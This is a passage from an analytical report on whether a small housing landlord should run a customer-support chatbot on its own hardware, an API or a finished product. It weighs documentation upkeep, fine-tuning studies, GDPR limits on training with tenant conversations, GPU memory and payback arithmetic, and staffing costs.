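The models in that test date from 2024 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Newer ones very likely do better, though a small in-house model is closer to those than to GPT-5.4. Either way, it is easier to remove last year's policy from the index than to rely on the model not to use it. Where personal data is involved, the German authorities consider the organisation legally required to check regularly that its reference documents are current and complete. Each page needs a named owner and a review date, and somebody has to delete the old version when a new one is added.

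Support workers may follow rules that nobody has written down, such as waiving a customer's first late fee. If a chatbot refuses to waive that fee, software that compares its answer with the documents won't detect the error, because the two match. Only someone who knows the practice can spot it. One way to collect such rules is to ask support workers, for two or three weeks, to make a note whenever they do something the documents don't cover or don't allow.

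Some of these rules will be awkward to publish. A team may waive the fee only for tenants who ask nicely or seem to be struggling, but once the rule is in the knowledge base, every tenant gets the waiver. Managers may reasonably prefer to leave that decision to workers. The chatbot then needs an instruction to escalate waiver requests, and the organisation has to exclude those conversations from the ones it expects to automate.

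### When fine-tuning helps

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model on past conversations teaches it how to reply much more reliably than it teaches it facts. Fine-tuning therefore probably won't remove the need for all this tidying, even though the conversations presumably contain the workers' knowledge.

Tone is the easiest thing to teach a chatbot. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) reports training a model with only 1 billion parameters to answer in a natural spoken style. Fine-tuning worked better than written instructions, even with just 100 examples, and the content of the answers stayed much the same. The examples were artificial and based on Wikipedia, so the method needed no customer data.

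Sorting requests also improves a great deal. In the broadest recent comparison on support data, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, fine-tuned thirteen open-weight models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on eight tasks, four of them using real call and meeting transcripts from Dialpad, the communications company where the researchers work. The results for three of the tasks show the pattern:

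| Task | 0.6 billion parameters: before → after | 8 billion parameters: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a message into one of 27 types | 38.8 → 91.6 | 89.7 → 99.5 |
| Labelling the outcome of a call | 2.9 → 73.3 | 37.5 → 84.1 |
| Answering from supplied help articles | 28.8 → 37.2 | 49.0 → 39.6 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct labels, and the last gives a score for how many words an answer shares with an expert's. On that last task, fine-tuning helped the smallest model but hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the model, reduced the damage, with the score falling from 49.0 to 45.8.

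The drop is weaker evidence than the gains in sorting. Laskar and colleagues had only 200 training examples for the help articles, all simulated and in a different style from the experts' answers, so a fine-tuned model may have lost points for wording. When another model graded the public writing tasks for quality, it gave the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model a slightly higher average than the original. It is safer to conclude that a few hundred mediocre examples can undo something the model already did well than that fine-tuning makes models worse at using documents.

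The study also found that training a model on new tasks one at a time can make it worse at earlier ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's score for sorting messages fell from 99.5 to 25.9 after it was trained on three other tasks in turn. With LoRA, it fell to 78.6. Training on all four tasks together kept the score at 97.7, but an organisation using this method has to keep all its old training data and retrain the model on every task each time it adds a new one.

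In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026) tested whether small fine-tuned models can match larger ones that only receive instructions. They fine-tuned nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on artificial bank support conversations. Each model received a summary of the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. Three people who did not know which model had written each reply rated replies from five of the small models and three larger commercial ones on a scale of 1 to 5.

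| Model | Overall rating | Rating for suitability to the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.63 | 4.29 |
| Virtuoso-Large (72 billion parameters) | 4.53 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.19 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned (best small model rated) | 4.15 | 3.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned (worst small model rated) | 2.69 | 2.15 |

The best small model, which can run on a laptop, came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was further behind GPT-4.1. When another AI model compared their replies directly, it preferred GPT-4.1's 67.0% of the time and the small model's 17.9%. Gemma's low score shows that the same training can fail badly on a different model of about the same size. These models are now old, but a similar gap probably remains between small and large models of the same generation.

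However, the small model beat GPT-4.1 on word overlap with the reference replies, because it had learned their style from similar replies in training. An organisation that judges its fine-tuned model by how closely it resembles old replies could be misled in the same way. Since the bank was invented, the study also couldn't test whether the replies were true of real accounts and policies, which is what matters most to a landlord.

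Unlike artificial tickets, real ones contain out-of-date prices and response times, as well as workers' mistakes. A model trained to imitate them cannot distinguish a mistake from a good answer. If one worker has wrongly told hundreds of tenants that they are not allowed to paint their walls, the fine-tuned model may tell other tenants the same thing.

A subtler problem is that workers write about things they have just done. A worker might write "I've spoken to the plumber and he'll be with you by four" after speaking to the plumber, but a chatbot trained on thousands of such replies may write the same sentence without having contacted anyone.

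Retrieval and fine-tuning can work together. The DSK cites advice from the Fraunhofer IESE research institute against using fine-tuning to teach a model knowledge, but it also cites a study in which retrieval and fine-tuning each improved the results independently. A landlord might fine-tune a very small model to sort incoming messages and use an unmodified model with good documents to answer them. For the example organisation, even the sorting model is hard to justify at 5,000 conversations a month, because an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model already sorted about 90% of messages correctly.

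### Personal data in past conversations

The tenant with the broken boiler gave a name and address and mentioned a baby in the flat. Other tenants mention illness, debt or a violent partner. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using such information, and a legal basis for using it to answer a tenant doesn't automatically cover training a model on it. The UK has a similar law.

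Organisations that train on old tickets will usually rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require each customer's consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of EU data protection authorities, sets out three steps for relying on it. First, the organisation must name a lawful, specific and real interest, which can be building a chatbot to help users. Second, it must show that it needs the data and that no less intrusive method would work. Third, it must weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the data, taking into account whether they could reasonably expect this use.

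Showing that the data is necessary looks like the hardest step for a landlord. If 100 artificial examples can teach a model to write in a friendly tone, it is difficult to argue that the same purpose requires 600,000 real conversations. Reasonable expectations are also a problem, since someone who reported a leak in 2019 is unlikely to have expected their messages to help train a language model. Health details need an additional, narrower justification under the GDPR.

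Removing names and addresses before training helps protect privacy. Laskar and colleagues, for example, used transcripts from which Dialpad had removed personal details. Free text is hard to clean completely, though, because a description can identify someone without naming them. Everyone in the building would recognise "the lady on the ground floor whose husband died in the lift".

Training a model on personal data doesn't automatically make that data anonymous. The European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. An organisation that runs somebody else's model also has to make a reasonable check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. This check is limited for open-weight models because developers seldom publish their full training data.

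The law may become more permissive. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on changing the GDPR. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the amended law would state explicitly that developers and operators of AI may rely on legitimate interest, which many already do on disputed grounds. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the existing definition of personal data would stay. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, so an organisation planning a project now should work to the current rules.

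Under those rules, a tenant can ask the landlord to delete personal data, which is much easier if the data is in a document index than in a trained model. Software can find each passage in an index as a separate entry. Once someone deletes the entry and the document it came from, searches can't return it. A trained model has no such entry, because the tenant's conversation slightly changed millions of numbers that every other conversation also changed. The DSK describes the problem of how people can exercise their data rights inside language models as largely unsolved.

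The dependable remedy is to train again without that tenant's conversations. This is easier with LoRA, because the adapter is a separate file and the original model was never trained on the tickets, so the organisation can delete the adapter and train another. Cooray and colleagues needed 5 to 14 hours on one GPU for each of their small models. But somebody then has to test the new adapter, and repeat the process after the next request.

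An index also lets the organisation control who sees what, but someone has to set up that control. The DSK points out that such control is impossible for information inside a model. Past conversations should stay out of any index that a public chatbot searches, or one tenant's question about arrears could bring up details from another tenant's conversation.

### Testing the documents on a new employee

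Before paying for any software, a manager can check whether a new employee could answer customers' questions correctly from the documents alone.

An organisation can test its knowledge base with a batch of real questions from last month, chosen at random so that they include both routine and difficult ones. A new employee, or a colleague from accounts who has never answered a tenant, answers them using the knowledge base and its search box. This person may look up an account if the chatbot could do so, but may not ask anyone for help. An experienced support worker then marks the answers.

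The wrong answers show what work is still needed. If the new employee found nothing, somebody has to write a page. If they found two conflicting answers, a manager has to choose one and delete the other. If the answer depended on an account the chatbot won't be able to see, more documentation won't help, and the organisation has to either connect the chatbot to that system or have a worker handle the question. If the experienced worker says the answer depends on who is asking, the question should probably go to a worker as well.

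A new employee has an advantage over a chatbot because people hesitate when they notice that a policy is dated 2019 or that a rule sounds odd. An employee's good result therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot will cope with the same questions. But if a sensible adult can't find the answer in an afternoon, a chatbot has little chance of finding it, even with a better model.

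## Hardware and the cost of each conversation

How soon an in-house model pays for itself depends mostly on how busy its graphics card is. Some researchers argue that it happens quickly, because an API supplier charges for every token, while an organisation buys a graphics card once and then pays only for electricity. But a support chatbot at a housing association would leave the card idle most of the time.

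### How much memory a model needs

A GPU runs a model quickly only if the whole model fits in the GPU's own memory. The parameters take up

$$\text{memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, and 32 GB at one byte. Four-bit formats reduce this to about 18 GB, slightly more than half a byte per parameter, because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory.

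This compression, called quantisation, makes the model slightly worse. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested consumer cards for small and medium-sized firms. Models in Nvidia's four-bit format produced tokens 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit versions and lost 2–4% in quality, though they measured quality on general tests, not support conversations.

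The model also needs working memory for each reply in progress. It stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. In a typical design with 32 billion parameters, the model has 64 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes each:

$$64 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes}$$

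That is about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A call with 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens therefore needs about 0.84 GB. A four-bit model leaves 14 GB free on the RTX 5090, enough for about 16 such calls at once, or perhaps a dozen when other software is using some of that memory. At one byte per parameter, the same model fills the card, leaving no room for even one conversation. Knoop and Holtmann counted a set-up as workable only if the model and at least four simultaneous requests fitted in memory.

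### Speed and peak load

To write a token, the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from its memory. The RTX 5090 reads up to 1.8 terabytes a second, so with an 18 GB model it can write at most 100 tokens a second for one tenant. A 200-token reply takes at least two seconds.

The GPU processes input faster per token than output because it handles all the input tokens together. At about two operations per parameter per token, processing 3,000 tokens takes $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or roughly one second on a card that sustains $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The whole call takes about three seconds.

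Suppose each of the example organisation's 5,000 monthly conversations needs six calls to the model, some to answer the tenant and others to choose a search or read the result of a look-up. That makes 30,000 calls a month. If they all arrive during 160 office hours, one arrives every 19 seconds on average, and the card is busy for about 25 of those hours.

The organisation can't buy a card for the average hour, though. If the heating fails in a tower block and 60 tenants write within ten minutes, the chatbot has to make 360 calls, or 0.6 a second, more than eleven times the average rate. The number of calls in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each call takes:

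$$0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$$

In practice there would be more, because simultaneous calls slow each other down. The GPU should still keep up, since it can read the parameters once to write the next token of several replies. Tenants would wait a few seconds longer. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply would probably fall behind.

One good consumer card is therefore fast enough for this organisation, provided the model is small. But the card is idle for about 84% of office hours and all night. An API supplier also has to buy enough hardware for peak demand, but it can keep its machines much busier because it serves thousands of customers whose peaks come at different times.

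### The claim that small models pay for themselves in three months

Pan and colleagues' cost-benefit analysis is the best-developed case for owning the hardware. They compare nine open-weight models with commercial APIs and report 54 scenarios, but their results table covers only five APIs, which makes 45. Hardware costs range from $2,000 for one RTX 5090 to $240,000 for sixteen A100 data-centre GPUs. The break-even time runs from 0.3 months for a small model compared with Claude 4 Opus, an expensive API model, to 69.3 months for the largest model compared with GPT-5. Pan and colleagues conclude that small models break even within about three months.

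Their formula sets the price of the hardware plus electricity equal to the API charges it replaces. Solved for the number of months, it is

$$t^* = \frac{C_{\text{hardware}}}{C_{\text{API}} - C_{\text{electricity}}}$$

where the two costs in the bottom line are monthly. For the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 on a $2,000 card, Pan and colleagues calculate that the card can produce 126.7 million tokens a month. They price a third of these as input and two thirds as output. At GPT-5's prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the API would charge $897. Electricity for 160 hours costs $13.80. The result is $2{,}000 / (897 - 13.80)$, or 2.26 months.

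That is correct only if the organisation would otherwise have bought all 126.7 million tokens. Pan and colleagues describe small businesses as using fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but promise them the same quick return. At 10 million tokens a month, the API bill is $70.83 and the same formula gives a payback period of 35 months.

The cost also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. In the call described above, a support chatbot reads 15 tokens for each one it writes, and input is much cheaper than output. The table gives the break-even time in months for EXAONE on a $2,000 card under each assumption.

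| API model replaced | 126.7 million tokens, two thirds output | 10 million tokens, two thirds output | 10 million tokens, one sixteenth output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 35 | 480 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.4 | 21 | 84 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |

If the alternative is GPT-5, the time to break even grows from about ten weeks to 40 years, because the API bill falls to $17.97 and electricity for the in-house model offsets most of that saving. The claim is stronger for Claude 4 Opus, but an organisation that could manage with a 32-billion-parameter model had little reason to pay for Opus.

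Pan and colleagues list EXAONE as needing 32 GB and put it on a 32 GB card, which leaves no working memory. They also give the card's speed as 200 tokens a second. The card reads memory at 1.8 terabytes a second, so it can read the 32 GB model only 56 times a second. With ordinary software, each reply gains at most one token per reading, so the card would have to write at least four replies at once to reach 200 tokens a second, and it doesn't have enough memory for even one. A four-bit version of the model would solve this, with a small loss of quality.

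The hardware cost covers the graphics cards but not the rest of the computer, and the eight-hour day leaves out evenings and weekends, when tenants may particularly want a chatbot. The formula also omits staffing and maintenance costs, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. Two less important inconsistencies are that the monthly capacity requires 176 hours of work, not the stated 160, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have different break-even times despite identical prices.

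### What the example organisation would pay now

The example organisation's 30,000 calls add up to 90 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens a month. Most small businesses in Pan and colleagues' description use less than a tenth of that, so this is a fairly generous test of the case for owning a card. At GPT-5's prices the bill would be

$$90 \times 1.25 + 6 \times 10 = 172.50$$

dollars a month, or about three and a half cents a conversation. A $2,000 card would pay for itself in a little over a year.

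Both prices have changed since. OpenAI's newer models include the cheap GPT-6 Luna, the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol and the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's price list gives the Luna price, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the other two. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). The coding study by Peng and colleagues lists July 2026 prices for two open-weight models that suppliers also sell through APIs.

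The card has become much more expensive. In mid-November the cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (Tom's Hardware). The last column below uses that price and $13.80 a month for electricity.

| API model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill | Cost per conversation | Time for the card to pay for itself |
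|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $12 | 0.24 cents | Never |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | $0.30 / $1.20 | $34 | 0.7 cents | 27 years |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $152 | 3 cents | 4 years |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $240 | 4.8 cents | 2 years 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $960 | 19 cents | 7 months |

GPT-6 Luna costs less than the electricity needed to run the card. This comparison is slightly unfair because it assumes the card draws full power throughout office hours. If the card drew power only during its 25 working hours, electricity would cost about $2 a month, and the organisation would get its money back in 56 years.

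A model that fits on one consumer card is no substitute for Astra, so the seven months in the last row is misleading. It is fairer to compare such a model with the cheapest API model that answers tenants at least as well. MiniMax M3 has 428 billion parameters and is very likely better than a 32-billion-parameter model of the same age, so the upper rows are closer to the choice an organisation would actually face.

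Reasoning could raise the API bill. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for it as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists "low" as the least reasoning a developer can choose for that model, so developers cannot turn reasoning off. If reasoning raised the output from 200 to 1,000 tokens a call, the monthly bill would double to $24 with Luna and $480 with Sol.

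Caching, however, lowers the cost, because the chatbot sends the same standing instructions with every call and suppliers charge less for input they have recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Willison gives a price of $0.40 per million cached input tokens, compared with the usual $8. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens came from the cache each time, the Astra bill would fall from $960 to about $504, plus a charge for storing the text. A chatbot with few conversations may save less, since stored text can expire between them.

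An organisation mainly worried about where its data goes can pay OpenAI 10% more for eligible models to have the data processed in a chosen region. This adds $24 to a $240 monthly bill, far less than the cost of a private machine, but the messages still go to an outside company.

Speech costs much more than text. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for its GPT-Live 1 voice model, and charges separately for the text model and tools. If all 5,000 conversations were five-minute phone calls, the voice charge alone would be $1,250 a month. Landlords such as ForHousing receive most of their contacts by phone, so this figure is more relevant to them than the price of a webchat.

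### Falling API prices and rising card prices

Buying a card is less likely to save money if API prices fall, as they did sharply in 2026. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the price of Luna's predecessor before and after a cut on 30 July. The example organisation would have paid $126 a month at the old price and $25 after the cut. The $12 price came in September with GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) says Luna also scores better on tests than the model it replaced.

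TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. An owner also needs a plan for a broken card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported that the card disappeared from online retailers in the United States in September and that resellers asked up to $9,500 for one. Buying a spare in advance at the November price would bring the total to $13,198 and double every payback time in the table.

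If API prices rise again, an organisation that owns its hardware won't be affected. One that uses an open-weight model through an API has some protection too, because it can move to another host.

### When volume changes the answer

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the cost of idle time. Patil ran three open-weight models on rented H100 data-centre GPUs and sent them between 1 and 200 requests a second. The cost varied from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, but load also has a large effect. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25. Patil criticises Pan and colleagues for assuming that the GPU is always fully used.

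Even Patil's lowest rate is about 19 times the example organisation's average. At Patil's price of $6.98 an hour, renting one H100 for 160 office hours would cost $1,117 a month, which is more than Astra's bill. Spread over 6 million output tokens, that is $186 per million. The experiment used random text sent at a steady average rate, so the exact prices won't carry over to a real helpdesk. The cost per token will surely still rise as use falls, because the rental company charges for every hour whether or not anybody writes in.

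Owning the hardware looks much better at high volume. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that a consumer card breaks even in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, more than nine times what the example organisation uses. They put the cost of their own hardware at $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, including the card but not staff. They assumed 2025 card prices, and GPT-6 Luna now costs the example organisation an average of $0.125 per million tokens, so much of the advantage they found over cheap APIs has probably gone.

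The developer in the study by Peng and colleagues used 15.3 billion tokens in 28 days with Claude Opus, about 160 times as many as the example organisation's tenants would use in a month. A coding tool resends large parts of a program with every request, so 99.3% of the input came from the cache. Caching cut the API bill from $77,059 to $8,785.

For the 28 days with GLM, Peng and colleagues priced the company's four GPUs at the market rental rate of $16 an hour for the group. Reserving them around the clock would have cost $10,752, while paying for only 160 hours would have cost $2,560. They then added power, support and the developer's time for repairing faulty code:

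| Arrangement | Computing | Total with power, support and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus through an API | $8,785 | $9,774 |
| GLM on shared GPUs | $2,560 | $5,859 |
| GLM on reserved GPUs | $10,752 | $14,051 |

The in-house model was 40% cheaper or 44% more expensive, depending on who paid for the other 512 hours. The developer used 17 times as many tokens with Claude, partly because the coding program around it was wordier, so the two periods are not directly comparable. That difference doesn't change the effect of sharing the cost.

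A housing association with one chatbot has nobody to share the hardware with. If it rented the same four GPUs for office hours only, it would pay $2,560 a month to run GLM-5.2, compared with $152 through an API. API suppliers that host open-weight models in effect sell a share of a busy machine, and sharing a busy machine is also what made the in-house arrangement cheap for Peng's company.

### What cost can justify

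Saving on API charges can justify an in-house model when an organisation has a large and steady volume of work, or already owns a suitable machine with spare hours. To recover $6,599 in two years, a single support chatbot would have to save $275 a month. Without counting electricity, that takes about 115,000 conversations a month at Luna's 0.24 cents each, which is 23 times the example organisation's total.

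A small difference in quality can also cancel the saving. Running an in-house model on a card the organisation already owns would save about $226 a month compared with using GPT-6.2 Sol. If a support worker's time costs $25 an hour and each extra escalation takes ten minutes, 54 extra escalations a month, or about one conversation in a hundred, would use up that saving.

The price of the hardware is rarely a good reason to rule out an in-house model. Averaged over three years, one card and its electricity cost about $197 a month, or roughly $380 with a spare. If a law or a funder forbids outside data processing, a landlord with eight support workers can afford that. It should budget for the expense as the cost of keeping control over its data.

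API charges are also too small to determine whether replacing support workers saves money. If a chatbot running on Luna solved only one problem in ten, the charge per solved problem would still be 2.4 cents. The main expense is people's time. At $120 an hour, a contractor who spends one hour fixing the chatbot costs as much as ten months of Luna.

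## Staff and the full cost of running a model in-house

A chatbot needs people to look after it, however cheap the model is to run. Experienced support workers can learn part of this work, but keeping servers and software running takes an engineer. The example organisation has no engineers, so the cost of each arrangement depends largely on how much engineering it requires.

### The recurring jobs

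| Job | How often | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading conversations and marking wrong answers | Every week | A former support worker |
| Correcting the documents and the chatbot's instructions | Whenever a policy changes or a conversation reveals a gap | A former support worker |
| Testing the chatbot after each change | Several times a month | A former support worker, once an engineer has set up the test |
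| Installing security updates | At least monthly, and the same day for a serious flaw | An engineer, or an IT generalist with clear instructions |
| Keeping the server running | All the time | An engineer |
| Replacing the model | Every few months | An engineer, with a support worker to mark the new answers |
| Repairing connections to company systems | Whenever one of those systems changes | An engineer |
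| Responding when the chatbot fails at night | Unpredictably | An engineer on call |

Building on an API removes the need to run a server, and buying a finished product removes nearly all the engineering work. Under every arrangement, the organisation still has to read conversations and correct documents.

Staff without technical training have done this sort of work before. *Transparency in Maintenance of Recruitment Chatbots* (2019) describes chatbots that answered job applicants' questions at two very large companies. At each company, two to four recruiters were responsible for the 1,500 to 5,000 example questions used to train the chatbot. Parmiggiani and co-authors studied Selma, a chatbot at a Scandinavian welfare agency, where caseworkers took on training the chatbot as part of their job. The recruiters' chatbots were an older kind that only sorted questions into types, but support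 workers who can spot a wrongly sorted question should also be able to spot an error such as a wrong repair date.

The work does need proper time, though. In *AI as an organizational agent to nurture*, Maragno, Tangi and colleagues examined six public-sector case studies of customer service chatbots and describe the dedicated AI team that develops around them as a new form of organisation.

Testing is partly a technical job. Suppose the example organisation keeps 200 past questions with agreed answers and runs them again after rewriting the chatbot's instructions. A support worker can mark the answers in a day. The score drops from 184 right to 176, with 15 answers going from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. If the new instructions made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still turn up about 13% of the time, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Someone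 has to know enough statistics to ask for more test questions before blaming the instructions.

The purely technical jobs are hard to hand over because very different faults look alike from outside. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in large cloud services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. In many of these incidents, a support worker would see only that the chatbot wasn't replying.

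Someone with the right technical knowledge can sometimes fix slow replies with a simple change. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a machine with ten GPUs. With 100 people using it at once, 95% of replies arrived within 9.2 seconds. Running two copies of the model, each on five of the GPUs, cut that to 1.5 seconds without new hardware.

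The model may also need replacing after a short time. GLM-5.2 appeared 67 days after GLM-5.1, and the company that Peng and colleagues studied changed its in-house model files twice in 28 days, first to the new version and then to a different compressed copy of it. A landlord doesn't need to adopt every release that quickly.

### What happened at Grayhat

Grayhat Developers is a software company of under 40 people that relies heavily on AI to write code. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempt to move some of that work onto its own machine. The company was paying about $325 a month for commercial AI: $175 for seven Claude subscriptions, $140 for seven subscriptions to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and about $10 in usage charges.

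Grayhat first tried to replace all its paid models with open-weight ones, including Kimi and DeepSeek. On realistic consumer hardware, these were either too slow or not good enough for complicated code. The company kept the paid models for programming and gave simpler jobs, such as finding internal documents and writing up tasks, to a small open-weight model on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card.

Bazaz and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the commercial models' work was coordination of this simpler kind, and that the local model could take over about 90% of it. That is 27–36% of the total, or $88 to $117 of the monthly $325. They put the local model's operating cost at $10 to $30 a month. That leaves a saving of $58 to $107 a month, which would pay for less than two hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

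Even that saving may not have reduced Grayhat's actual spending. Subscriptions made up $315 of the $325, so moving a third of the work elsewhere lowers the bill only if the company also cancels some subscriptions. Bazaz and colleagues are careful to call the figure a "cost-equivalent".

Staff hardly used the first version. The demonstrations went well, but each employee had to set up the connections to the company's tools, and even engineers found this difficult. In 11 interviews, 8 of the 28 comments were about set-up. A second version, which Grayhat configured centrally, was more popular. Comments about set-up fell to 3, while comments about reliability rose from 2 to 7. The second batch of comments came from an online chat instead of interviews, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

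Running the system took more engineering than the company expected. Staff struggled to route requests across the internal network to the machine. They scheduled the server to run only when needed, bought a backup power supply for power cuts, and added monitoring tools to catch errors early. The monitoring "diverted engineering attention from other commercial work", and the whole team had to learn to monitor the servers.

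The savings are rough estimates because Grayhat set no formal baseline before it began, changed several things at about the same time, and judged the share of coordination work by observation. The system also served employees doing internal work, so the case can't show how many customer problems a local model would solve or what it would save a landlord.

Some of Grayhat's difficulties wouldn't arise with a support chatbot. Tenants have nothing to configure, and a question about rent dates is much easier for a model than work on a large program. But any in-house server needs a network connection, power and monitoring, and these matter more for a support chatbot. Grayhat could switch its server off when nobody was working, and its staff could go back to Claude if the local model failed, but a tenant who writes at 11 pm has no alternative if the chatbot is down.

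Grayhat's engineers could also diagnose faults themselves, but the example organisation would have to pay an outsider to diagnose each one before anybody could fix it. Grayhat still lost paid working time to a small server, so an organisation without engineers should expect to buy at least as much time, probably at a higher price.

### Where running a model in-house works

Branco and colleagues provide the best evidence that an in-house chatbot can match a commercial one. They built a rival to the chatbot that a big technology company supplies for Portugal's government portal, which covers more than 2,300 public services. Answers were scored from 0 to 5 on how closely they matched the correct ones. The team's 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.14 on direct questions, compared with 4.02 for the commercial chatbot, and 3.97 on wordier questions, compared with 4.01. The team had adapted their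 model from the same Llama model that graded the answers, which might have helped it slightly.

The experiment is good evidence that the technology works, but weaker evidence that it is affordable. A language technology group at the University of Lisbon built the system, and the paper doesn't count their time. Model size also mattered, because their 8-billion-parameter model scored only 2.84 on direct questions even with access to the documents.

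At very large volumes, the savings over an API can pay for the staff. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that running the model for a large conversational assistant costs about $200,000 a year in-house and $6 million through an API. The in-house figure excludes engineers, but the $5.8 million difference would pay for 29 of them at $200,000 each.

*Thomson* (2026) reports a much smaller saving of 19.7% from running GLM-5.2 in-house instead of paying outside hosts, on a system that had processed 370 billion tokens since April. The same percentage off the example organisation's $152 monthly bill for GLM-5.2 would save $30 a month, enough to pay for half an hour of an engineer's time.

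### Three routes for the example organisation

Peng and colleagues give a condition for an in-house model to be cheaper than an API:

$$\Delta C_{\text{compute}} > R \times \Delta T$$

The left side is the saving on computing, $R$ is a developer's hourly wage, and $\Delta T$ is the extra time the in-house model takes. The formula was written for time spent on coding tasks, but it works equally well for time spent on a server.

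At GPT-5's prices, the example organisation's API bill was $172.50 a month, between the current bills for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol. Running the model in-house would replace that bill with $13.80 of electricity, saving $158.70 a month. At $60 an hour, 2 hours and 39 minutes of extra staff work a month would cancel the saving. Ten hours would cost $600, more than the API bill, so the machine would never pay for itself even if the graphics card were free.

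A card would still pay for itself in 19 months if it replaced the $960 bill for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra is far more capable than any model the card can run.

A full comparison has to include the cost of building the chatbot and looking after its answers. The table assumes that a developer at $60 an hour spends 240 hours building the software for an in-house or API chatbot, then ten hours a month maintaining it. The in-house server takes another ten hours a month. Connecting a finished product to the repairs system takes 36 hours, plus two hours a month. With every option, a former support worker at $25 an hour spends 30 hours a month on documents, conversations and tests. These hours are guesses, and the engineering hours are probably too low. One-off costs, including the card, are spread over three years.

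The finished product used for comparison is Fin, a support chatbot that works with most helpdesk software. According to its price list, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, Fin charges $0.99 per "outcome", with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. If 30% of the 5,000 conversations end in an outcome, the organisation pays for 1,500.

| Monthly cost | Own machine | API with a hired developer | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
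| Model or product | $197 | $173 | $1,485 |
| Building or connecting it | $400 | $400 | $60 |
| Technical maintenance | $1,200 | $600 | $120 |
| Documents, conversations and tests | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Total | $2,547 | $1,923 | $2,415 |

The API costs less than the finished product once more than about 1,000 conversations a month (20%) end in a paid outcome. The in-house model becomes cheaper than the finished product at about 33%, but it still costs $624 a month more than the API.

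The finished product seems the best place for a non-technical organisation to start, although on these assumptions it isn't the cheapest option. For an extra $492 a month, the organisation avoids a 240-hour software project that might fail, and doesn't have to find a good developer who wants only ten hours of work a month. It can also stop paying if the chatbot turns out to be poor.

Fin can charge its price per outcome even when the customer's problem has not been solved. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer asks for no further help after its last answer, which can include a tenant who has given up. It also charges when the chatbot completes a set procedure and then passes the customer to a worker. For phone calls, Fin sets a separate price for each client organisation.

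These totals do not include an engineer on call. Covering the hours outside office hours, about 570 a month, with a standby payment of $5 an hour would add $2,850, more than everything else in the in-house column. An organisation of this size would do better to have its website show an emergency phone number whenever the chatbot stops responding, since tenants with a gas leak or a flood need that number anyway.

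### Outages, price rises and retired models

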